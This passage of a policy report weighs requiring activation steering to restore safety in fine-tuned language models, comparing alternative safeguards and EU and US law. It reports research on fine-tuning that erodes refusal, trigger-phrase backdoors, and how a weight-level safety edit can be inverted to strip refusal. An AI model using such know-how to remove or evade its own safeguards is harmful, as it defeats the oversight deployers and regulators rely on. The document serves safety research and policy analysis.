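The method is also limited for customised models because it uses the *unsteered* model as its standard of good behaviour. It can make a persona vector safer to use, but if fine-tuning has already weakened the model's safety, the correction is designed only to return the model to that weakened state. Li and Kasneci did not test whether a q found on an aligned base model still works on models fine-tuned from it.

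### Adding a safety vector to a product that already steers

Suppose that a company already steers its customer-service model towards a cheerful persona, and the law then requires a safety vector. If both vectors act at the same layer, the result is

h′ = h + αr + βs

where s is the persona direction, β is its strength, and both directions have length 1. The projection onto the refusal direction changes by α + β(r·s). When the persona points slightly away from refusal, r·s is negative and the persona cancels part of the safety vector.

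The right strength for a safety vector depends on which other steering vectors are active. In the earlier invented example, where the refusal threshold is 4, a safety vector with α = 2 lifts a harmful request from 3 to 5. Adding a persona vector with β = 6 and r·s = −0.2 subtracts 1.2, so the request ends at 3.8 and the model complies. Raising α to 2.5 brings the request to 4.3 and restores the refusal, while a borderline harmless request that started at 2.5 ends at 3.8 and still gets an answer. But if the company later switches the persona off, that harmless request rises to 5 and the model refuses it.

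Other forms of steering would interact differently with a persona. A proportional edit applied after the persona also amplifies the persona's effect. With the 50 per cent increase used earlier, the harmful request ends at (3 − 1.2) × 1.5 = 2.7, instead of 4.5 without the persona. In conditional steering, a persona vector at an early layer could move a request across the threshold, so that the safety vector stays off. Activation capping would limit any persona that takes the model too far from its ordinary assistant character, so the company might lose some of the persona it wanted.

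This arithmetic is only a first approximation, since Li and colleagues found that removing the overlap with r left most of the harm in place. Only an experiment can show how two vectors behave together, and none of the studies discussed here combined a safety vector with a persona vector. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by Teun van der Weij and others in which steering was less successful when it targeted several behaviours at once.

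The closest thing to a test is a preliminary experiment by Xiong and colleagues, who built a single vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. It kept the gain in helpfulness and damaged safety less than the pure compliance vector did. That is encouraging for a developer who can design for helpfulness and safety together, but a company that receives a ready-made safety vector for its base model family doesn't have that option.

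### Speed and engineering cost

Setting up steering takes only minutes. The studies discussed here do not measure how much it slows a model down, but it adds little arithmetic. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at all 32 layers takes about 131,000 additions per token, which is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the roughly 16 billion operations performed by a model with 8 billion weights. The actual delay could be larger if steering interrupts software optimised for speed. A weight edit such as SPECTRA adds no work at run time.

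Steering probably also makes a model more work to maintain. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests, including automated attacks, whenever they change the vector, the layer or the strength. Li and Kasneci's correction requires a separate search for each vector, with its own harmful, harmless and trait-related prompts. A company with five personas would have to compute five corrections and test at least five combinations, and it might have to repeat this work for each new fine-tuned checkpoint.

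Anyone who holds the weights can remove or reverse the steering, so requiring it can protect against drift and ordinary misuse but not against the deployer.

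## Other safeguards, and what fine-tuning providers use now

Even safe, reliable steering should be required only if no other safeguard works as well for the same cost. A provider could instead screen the training data, change the training method, repair the weights after training, add a separate classifier, or refuse to release a model that fails a test. These options need different kinds of access, so a company that runs a closed fine-tuning service can use all of them, while someone who downloads a finished model has fewer choices.

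### Screening the training data

Before training, a provider can run a classifier over the customer's examples and reject the dataset if it contains harmful text. This takes little compute, because the classifier reads each example only once. The check doesn't help a deployer who downloads a model someone else has already trained.

Screening also misses data that looks harmless. Stanford HAI reports that content moderation tools did not flag the 2023 obedience examples, and ordinary task data contains nothing for a screen to remove.

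Removing most of the harmful text from fine-tuning data may not be enough. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) mixed harmful examples into ordinary Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The models complied with 63 to 95 per cent of harmful test requests when 9 per cent of the examples were harmful, and with 70 to 93 per cent when only 1 per cent were. A screen that removed eight of every nine harmful examples would therefore have made little difference. However, the paper's standard training run goes through the data 20 times, which probably makes a few harmful examples more damaging than they would be in a shorter run.

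### Training methods that preserve safety

Goel and colleagues' own remedy is to restrain the model during training, and to restrain it more when an example looks dangerous. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a loss, L_task, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the answers in the training data. Their method minimises

L = (1 − β)·L_task + β·D

where D measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the aligned base. The weight β depends on a risk score s between 0 and 1:

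β = 0.1 + 0.8·s

An example with a risk score of 0.05 gives β = 0.14, so the model learns from it almost normally. A score of 0.95 gives β = 0.86, so training mainly pulls the model back towards the aligned base.

The score can come from a language model that rates the responses, or from a simple classifier applied to the aligned base model's activations just before that model would start to answer. The two methods gave nearly the same results, so the classifier, which takes less compute, seems sufficient.

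The researchers tested the method on two datasets: 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model then complied with, and its accuracy on the mathematics.

| Model | Before training | Harmful data: ordinary → adaptive | Maths data: ordinary → adaptive | Maths accuracy: before / ordinary / adaptive |
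|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 97.3 → 1.7 | 29.0 → 19.0 | 87 / 66 / 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 96.9 → 3.7 | 12.3 → 2.7 | 79 / 74 / 77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 96.3 → 6.7 | 10.7 → 1.0 | 73 / 63 / 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 96.9 → 5.7 | 14.3 → 11.7 | 89 / 74 / 79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 96.9 → 9.1 | 14.0 → 13.3 | 65 / 67 / 70 |

The method almost cancels the effect of harmful data. The maths results matter more for a rule aimed at ordinary customisers, and they are mixed. Both Llama models stayed close to their original safety, but Phi still complied with 19 per cent of harmful requests, and the method barely helped the smaller Qwen.

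This may be because the method relaxes when data looks safe, and harmless-looking data is what causes ordinary drift. Under the formula, a maths problem should have a risk score close to zero, so β should be close to its minimum.

The maths experiment is also a poor stand-in for real customisation, because ordinary fine-tuning on maths made four of the five models worse at maths, and a customiser would not use such a model.

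The method did much better against backdoors, for which there is no evidence that steering helps. Goel and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests normally but answer them when a trigger phrase appeared. In four of the five models, the trigger worked on 90 to 95 per cent of requests after ordinary training and on 4 to 18 per cent after adaptive training. However, the training examples were openly harmful requests, so the risk classifier could recognise them. It might miss a backdoor planted in innocent-looking examples.

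Among other training methods, constrained fine-tuning, which protects the first few tokens of each reply, held the harmful-response rate to between 4 and 14 per cent after training on the harmful data. Vaccine prepares the aligned base model before the customer's fine-tuning by disturbing its activations during safety training, and LISA alternates between safety data and the customer's data. The rate with these two methods was between 63 and 89 per cent.

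With the activation classifier, adaptive training takes no longer than ordinary fine-tuning but uses about twice the peak memory. Storing the aligned base model's outputs in advance cuts the extra memory to 25 per cent. However, the team estimates that the stored outputs for 300 long examples can fill 74 gigabytes. A dataset of 50,000 examples of the same length would need about 12 terabytes, so this method suits only small datasets.

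Only the person running the training can use these methods. A hosting company could build one into its service and cover every customer, but applying one to an existing customised model requires retraining it.

### Steering during training

Steering can be used as a training method. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used the difference-of-averages method to compute vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data that brought out these traits. Models whose activations had moved further along a trait's vector during fine-tuning showed that trait more strongly afterwards.

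The researchers compared two ways of using the vectors. Subtracting one from the finished model's activations reduced the trait but also lowered the model's MMLU score. In the other approach, which they called preventative steering, they *added* the vector for the unwanted trait during training only. If the vector already supplies the flattery found in the training data, for example, training doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce it. When the researchers removed the vector after training, the model showed less of the trait than an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept more of its general ability than the model they had steered afterwards.

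This result weakens the case for requiring steering at run time, because the same kind of vector did less damage when the researchers applied it during fine-tuning. However, they tested only two small models, and they studied character traits rather than refusal. Preventative steering also falls outside the definition of steering proposed above, which covers changes made after fine-tuning, so a customiser who used it would get no credit under a rule that required steering.

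### Repairing the weights afterwards

Weight restoration repairs a finished model without further training. The simplest version, task arithmetic, adds a multiple of the difference between two reference models:

θ′ = θ_fine-tuned + α(θ_safer − θ_base)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. RESTA, described earlier, uses the same idea with a deliberately unsafe reference model instead of a safer one.

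*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best basis for a like-for-like comparison. Its library, SafeTune, puts weight restoration, safety-preserving training, unlearning and steering under one interface and scores them with the same tests. (Unlearning trains a finished model to move away from a list of harmful answers while keeping its behaviour on a list of good ones.) The researchers, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than the aligned model it started from.

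The table shows four of those combinations, with the average percentage of harmful requests refused across seven benchmarks. A higher figure is better.

| Model and training data | Aligned base | After fine-tuning | Weight restoration | Safety-preserving training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
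| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Weight restoration takes seconds and was enough when drift was mild. The slower methods take hours of computing but achieved higher refusal rates when drift was severe.

Nine of the twelve repairs left the model refusing more than its aligned base. Weight restoration probably has this effect because its safer reference model is the aligned base after extra training on human judgements of helpful and harmless answers. The repair adds that safety training, which the aligned base never had.

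A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones. SafeTune includes a test for over-refusal, but the comparison omits those scores and gives complete ability scores only for the maths and law models. In one of these tests, a repair method called SCRUB reduced maths accuracy to zero, so a high refusal rate alone can't show that a repaired model is usable.

The drift may be larger here than in the models customisers keep. Seth and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, and Vishnubhotla's team found that safety often fell during the first two passes and then recovered. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

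The comparison does not include steering. Seth and colleagues left it out because it produces no repaired checkpoint and, in their view, addresses a different deployment question, although SafeTune can run a steered model through the same tests. The comparison therefore doesn't test premise 5 of the case for compulsory steering, that no rival does as well for the cost, even though it is the setting best suited to doing so.

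#### Two worked cases

Weight restoration, like steering, needs tuning for each model. For example, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. Task arithmetic, a weight edit that took three seconds, raised the rate to 72 per cent when its strength was carefully chosen. At full strength, the same edit cut the refusal rate to 13.5 per cent and medical accuracy from about 51 to 21 per cent.

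SafeMerge, which edits only the layers that have moved away from the safe reference, also reached 72 per cent, restoring about half of the lost refusals without reducing medical accuracy. RESTA gained only 2.5 points on HarmBench and lost 5 on another benchmark, although it had matched the Safety Direction Adapter's overall gain in Han and Takahashi's test.

The other case is adding steering to a repaired model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and tested whether it refused requests to discriminate against borrowers. "Biased answers" are those that justify a decision by a protected characteristic such as sex or religion.

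| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Discriminatory requests refused | Biased answers | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After weight restoration | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| With steering added | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Steering improved every figure, which is encouraging for using the two methods together, but the gains on lending are tiny. All the percentages in those two columns fit a test of 24 prompts. If so, steering produced one extra refusal and two fewer biased answers. The steered model was still more biased than the original. The system also ran an output filter, and the researchers do not report its separate effect.

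Their diagnosis placed most of the damage in the model's later layers, but strong steering there made the model much less useful. Gentler steering in early layers worked better, so the location of the fine-tuning damage was a poor guide to where to steer.

Anyone who has the customised model's weights and suitable reference models can use weight restoration. Someone has to train the safer reference model first, but the same reference model can serve a whole family of models built on the same base. Unlearning takes more resources and requires a list of harms to forget. Its effects may also be shallow. Seth and colleagues cite work by Jakub Łucki and others in which light fine-tuning brought back dangerous behaviour that unlearning had suppressed.

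### External classifiers

An external classifier checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. It needs only text, so anyone who controls the product can add one, including a customer who uses a closed model through an API and has no access to its activations.

A text classifier has an advantage over steering across a base family because it is a separate model. Fine-tuning can move a language model's refusal direction or weaken the layers that use it, but it cannot change the classifier. Unlike HyperSafe, the classifier also doesn't need to be fitted to each checkpoint.

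A safety classifier can fail on a customised model because fine-tuning changes the text it has to judge. Llama Guard, for example, labelled one-letter answers unsafe. A general classifier may also miss harms specific to a field, such as a polite but discriminatory reason for refusing a loan.

The relative overhead of an external classifier depends on the size of the customised model. A small classifier adds relatively little to a large model on a server. On a laptop running Llama-3.2-1B, an 8-billion-weight classifier would need roughly eight times as much memory as the model itself, whereas steering takes a vector of 2,048 numbers. The case for steering over an external classifier is therefore strongest for small local models, although a weight edit adds just as little overhead.

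### Testing with the power to block

A provider can also test each fine-tuned model and withhold any that fail. Unlike a rule that requires a particular repair, this lets the customiser choose any method that works. The test itself does not make a model safer, so if a model fails, the customiser still has to change the data, retrain or apply a repair.

SafeTune's seven safety benchmarks contain 4,015 prompts, and the over-refusal test adds 1,320. Software can run the prompts and label the responses. A hosting company can afford this, but it is a burden for a hobbyist who releases a new checkpoint every week.

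Whether a provider approves a model can depend on which test it uses. One Llama-3.1-8B model that Seth and colleagues trained on medical data refused 79.5 per cent of harmful requests on HarmBench but only 22.1 per cent on AdvBench. In the lending case, scores on general benchmarks fell by just four points while the share of biased answers rose from about two-thirds to nearly all. A provider that used only HarmBench for the medical model, or only general benchmarks for the lending model, could have approved a model with an obvious fault.

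### What providers do now

OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI stopped new training by customers who had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, that date is 23 October 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning, the standard kind that trains on example answers, only for its GPT-4.1 family.

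OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets the minimum dataset at ten examples. In 2023, ten harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, so this minimum does not protect against such an attack.

OpenAI also appears to test finished models. Fraser's team found a safety evaluation in the service's log, and a customer reported failing one in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. The customer had retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings and random seed on a dataset that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. One customer's account is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, a provider's test can give different results for the same training data and settings.

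Microsoft's checks are better documented. In March 2025, Microsoft screened training data on its Azure cloud service for categories such as hate and self-harm. If harmful content exceeded a set severity, the job failed, and Microsoft told the customer which categories had caused the failure and did not charge for the job. Microsoft also tested the trained model for harmful responses before making it available. These checks may have changed by late 2026, but the company still promotes the service. In its February 2026 blog post *Beyond the Prompt*, Microsoft recommends fine-tuning to get consistent outputs that comply with a company's policies.

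We have not confirmed whether Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning, or how they, Mistral and the companies that host open-weight models screen data or test the resulting models.

The OpenAI and Microsoft documents describe conventional safeguards, not steering. No provider is known to have said it steers customers' fine-tuned models in a deployed product. The lack of such statements is weak evidence about companies whose practices are unconfirmed, and any provider could steer its models without announcing it.

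### Software that supports steering

Deployers who want to steer an open model can use existing software. SafeTune can steer a model through Hugging Face's standard library by attaching a hook, a small function that changes a layer's output as the model runs. It can also steer models in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users at once. Seth and colleagues also cite EasySteer, a 2025 framework built specifically for steering.

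SafeTune's other vLLM option changes the model's next-word probabilities instead of its activations, so it would not count as steering under the definition above. A rule would have to distinguish between the two options even though the same command runs either one.

Compliance may not be cheap for every deployer, even though research software exists. SafeTune's licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audit, but commercial use requires a separate licence. The library also attaches its own component to vLLM, and someone has to maintain that component as vLLM changes. A weight edit avoids this maintenance because any program that can run the model can run the edited version.

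### How the safeguards compare

Steering's clearest advantage is that it can be applied to a finished model without the training data. Someone who has only the checkpoint cannot screen that data or repeat the training more safely. But they can usually apply weight restoration in seconds or put a classifier around the model. None of the studies discussed here compares steering with either alternative on the same customised models and also measures over-refusal and lost ability. Until one does, there is no good basis for requiring steering over either alternative.

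| Safeguard | Who can apply it | Cost per model | Evidence across fine-tuned models | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Whoever holds the training data | One reading of each example | Attacks with unflagged examples have succeeded | Harmless data that causes drift; small amounts of harmful data |
| Safety-preserving training | Whoever runs the training | From little extra time to hours of retraining; often more memory | Strong on harmful data, mixed on harmless data | Models already trained |
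| Preventative steering | Whoever runs the training | A vector for each trait, added during training | Two small models, character traits only | Refusal not tested |
| Weight restoration | Anyone with the weights and reference models | Seconds, plus tuning and testing | Good for mild drift, partial for severe drift | Wrong strength can damage the model; over-refusal scores missing |
| Unlearning | Anyone with the weights and lists of good and bad answers | Further training | High refusal rates in four combinations | Over-refusal scores missing; later training may undo it |
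| External classifier | Anyone who controls the product | A second model at run time | HyperSafe strong on held-out models; text classifiers need no fitting | Unfamiliar outputs, specialist harms, removal by the deployer |
| Testing with power to block | A host or other gatekeeper | Thousands of prompts | Applies to any model, but benchmarks disagree | Does not repair; misses what it does not test |
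| Activation steering | Anyone who can change the activations or weights | Minutes to set up, plus tuning and testing | Modest average gains; about one model in three worse overall with the adapter | Over-refusal, deliberate removal of refusal, backdoors |

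## Who could apply steering, and whom the law holds responsible

A duty to steer works only if it falls on someone who can change the model's activations or weights, and if someone else can check the result. Who can do these things depends largely on where the model runs. The law does not always bind the same people, and AI-specific rules in Europe and the United States place few safety duties on most people who fine-tune a model.

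### Who controls the activations

Control over a model's weights and the software that runs it differs across four common arrangements.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, only the developer can add or remove a steering vector. An outsider can send test prompts to measure how often the model gives harmful responses. But a low rate might come from an output filter, so only an inspection of the developer's systems would show that steering was switched on.

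A hospital that runs a fine-tuned Llama on its own servers controls both the weights and the software. It can install steering, test it and turn it off without anyone outside noticing. Meta could publish a vector for all models built on the same base, but has no way to install it on the hospital's servers. An outside inspector would normally need the hospital's cooperation to check whether steering is on. But if the fine-tuned weights are public and the service returns next-word probabilities, the inspector could run the same weights with and without the vector and see which version matches the service.

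When a hosting company runs open-weight models for its customers, the host and the customer share control over steering. The host controls the software and can add a vector at run time. The customer supplies the checkpoint and can edit its weights before uploading it, or take it to a host that doesn't steer. The host needs to know which aligned base the checkpoint came from, because a vector made for one base family does not fit another. Published descriptions may not identify the base reliably, as two models in Han and Takahashi's audit suggest.

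On a phone or laptop, the user has the file. The maker of an app can ship weights that already contain a safety edit, but anyone who can open the file can replace it. The edit is also reversible. The Safety Direction Adapter replaces a matrix W with (I + λvvᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix, v is the safety direction and λ is the strength. Multiplying the result by

I − (λ / (1 + λ))·vvᵀ

gives back W. With λ = 0.2, the fraction is one-sixth. A user who has the published adapter file has everything needed for this calculation, and could more easily download the unedited checkpoint. Nobody else can check a model that runs offline on a private device.

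| Arrangement | Who can steer | Who can check | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and served by the original developer | The developer | The developer; outsiders can test only the answers | The developer |
| Open weights served by the deployer | The deployer | The deployer, or an inspector it lets in | The deployer |
| Open weights served by a hosting company | The host at run time; the customer by weight edit | The host; the customer can test the answers | The host, or the customer by changing checkpoint or host |
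| Model on the user's device | The app maker before release; the user afterwards | The user | The user |

### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for a model on its provider, the person or company that develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when fine-tuning turns a customiser into a provider. The Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Small open models can exceed that threshold. One of the Commission's unnamed examples has 1.7 billion parameters (weights) and took about 3.7 × 10²³ operations to train.

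A customiser becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. It suggests estimating compute with

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

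6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The threshold is 500,000 times higher. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. The customiser therefore exceeds the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. Each pass through the data counts, but with five passes the threshold would still be 100,000 times higher than the customiser's total.

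A customiser who cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is still roughly 70,000 times more than the fine-tuning in the example. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines leave open whether one customiser's successive modifications are counted together. This hardly matters for ordinary fine-tuning, since it would take half a million rounds the size of the example to reach the threshold.

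Compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, because ten harmful examples were enough to undo refusal in 2023. The European Commission chose compute because it reflects the amount of training and developers can estimate it fairly easily, but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission also expects few modifications to reach the compute threshold at present.

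A regulator could argue that removing refusal from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so took little compute, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission treats the figure as the test and tells developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, which makes that argument harder. Neither these answers nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so an ordinary customiser has little reason to expect action.

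Crossing the threshold would not normally create a duty to repair the model either. The new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. Duties to assess and reduce risk apply only if the original was a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Someone who releases a checkpoint as a hobby may be outside these rules, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

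### What the original developer still owes

Neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that it stays with the original provider, unless the customiser puts the model on the market under its own name. The guidelines give this some indirect support, because they justify the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

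On that reading, a developer could be responsible for customised models it has never seen, because the Act does not require customisers to report their changes. Orrick advises developers to use contracts that require customisers to report fine-tuning, give developers the right to audit and limit which modifications are allowed. Such a contract could also require a deployer to keep a safety vector installed.

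This is harder with open weights. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties if the licence lets anyone modify the model freely and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a clause that forbade users to remove a vector would restrict modification, so the developer would probably lose the exemption. Meta has less to lose, because Llama's licence already requires companies with very large numbers of users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence.

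The law is clearer when customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service. The Commission decides case by case who modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. In a closed service, the developer controls the weights. The Commission also treats any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer counts as having modified the model, its duties for the base model would therefore extend to every customised version it serves.

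For a model with systemic risk, those duties include assessing and reducing risk throughout the model's life. One way to comply is to follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter's definition of a model includes versions "fine-tuned for different purposes". Its main requirement for mitigations is that they be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and it lists fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure.

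That wording covers deliberate removal of safeguards more plainly than accidental drift. The reporting rules can cover drift, because they require a company that signs the Code to update its report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, when further training materially changes what a model can do or tends to do. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Ordinary drift in one customer's model may be too small to count as material.

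The chapter's examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse, but not steering. Two broader examples could cover it: changing a model's behaviour in the interests of safety, and offering tools that let other people reduce the risk. A developer that published a safety vector for its base family could reasonably cite the second. The drafters also wanted recognition for alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, so a signatory could use steering but would not have to.

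A signatory that relied on steering would have to explain the limitations of steering to the AI Office. It would also need a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about mitigations, including the chance that someone circumvents or deactivates them. Steering is easy to deactivate when the weights are downloadable, so on its own it would be weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. The same steering vector would be a more credible safeguard in a closed service, where customers cannot access the activations.

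The Code also covers a narrower set of harms than the refusal benchmarks do. Signatories must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but only those that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small model that writes racist abuse after being customised has become less safe, but it hasn't created a systemic risk in this sense.

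The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, and that the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests covered safety, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. If a provider's information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

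### High-risk uses

A customiser is more likely to face safety duties because of what the model is used for than because of how much compute went into training it. The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and assess its compliance before release. Neither the classification nor these duties depend on training compute. A bank that put a small model into service under its own name to decide on loans would be the provider of a high-risk system whether it fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens or not at all.

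These rules do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The provider's description of a system's purpose largely decides whether it is high-risk. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A company that sells a customised general assistant could therefore take on these duties through careless marketing.

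According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the same draft treats linked components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A provider would then have to show that the model, the steering vector and any output filter work acceptably together. Steering could help the provider meet the requirements, but a refusal vector may address the wrong fault, as the bias that remained in the lending case suggests.

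A company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, or gives another company's ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer would become a provider by fine-tuning a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose.

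Steering could itself be such a change. Suppose a provider adds a safety vector to an approved system and the model begins to refuse legitimate questions from job applicants. If the original assessment did not allow for the vector and the refusals affect compliance, the provider needs a new assessment. It could avoid this by describing in the original assessment the vector and the range of strengths it might use.

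Mondaq reports that the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. It is unclear whether adding a steering vector would count as a significant change. If it did, an operator could avoid the rules by leaving an old model unrepaired, so a steering requirement would need an exception for safety repairs.

### State laws in the US

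California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to far larger models than most of those in the steering studies. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Only someone who uses, or intends to use, that much compute themselves counts as a "frontier developer." The threshold is about 200 million times the compute for the fine-tuning in the worked example, and about 140 times the compute for the original training of that 8-billion-parameter model.

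The Act requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. This requirement could cover a heavily retrained model that the developer releases itself, but whether it covers a private version made for one customer is less clear. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The Act does not require an independent audit.

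New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is also aimed at large developers of frontier models. We have not confirmed the audit terms in its final text or what Illinois requires. An audit duty on frontier developers would not by itself apply to a customiser, but it could apply to a fine-tuning service that a frontier developer runs.

### Where a steering requirement could attach

None of the EU or California rules described here requires steering by name. Under present law, such a requirement would fit best on a fine-tuning service run by the developer of a systemic-risk model. The developer can steer every customised version, its customers can't switch the steering off, and the AI Office can demand information and test the model. If the developer can't show that its customised models have a robust mitigation, the office could press it to act, though the developer could choose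 a mitigation other than steering. How much this would achieve is uncertain, because OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning service and a private company's other safeguards may already be adequate.

From December 2027, a steering requirement could also apply to providers of high-risk systems. A bank that holds its model's weights could apply steering itself and document the results. A bank that buys access to a closed model would have to rely on the model's developer to steer it, or use an external classifier.

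Hosting companies are well placed to steer many open-weight models at once, but current law gives little basis for requiring them to do so. When a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A company that runs customers' models does more than store them, but the Commission's guidelines don't clearly make it responsible for how safely those models behave. Legislators would probably have to create that duty.

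That leaves a company that serves a customised open model for an ordinary purpose, and a person who runs one at home. This group includes the people most likely to remove a safeguard deliberately. Both the company and the home user can steer, but these rules don't normally require either to keep the model as safe as its aligned base. General law on product liability, consumer protection or discrimination may still apply to the company if its model causes harm. A licence could require either to leave steering on, but the licensor would struggle to detect a breach by the company and could hardly detect one by the home user.

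## What a certificate would have to state and test

Anyone required to steer a model by law, contract or licence will need evidence that the steering works. The evidence so far comes mostly from researchers who chose the models, tests and judges themselves, but a certificate has to satisfy people who don't trust the applicant.

### Testing, audit and certification

In testing, someone runs prompts through a model and reports the results. In an audit, someone independent compares a company's claims and records with agreed criteria, such as by checking that the company tested the same checkpoint it now serves. In certification, an independent body vouches in writing that a defined product meets defined requirements, and it can later withdraw the certificate. Han and Takahashi call their study of public models an audit, but by these definitions it was testing, because they measured the models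 without vouching for any of them.

A test result describes the checkpoints tested, but a certificate for a base family would also apply to checkpoints that nobody has made yet, so it has to define which ones it covers.

### A claim that someone could check

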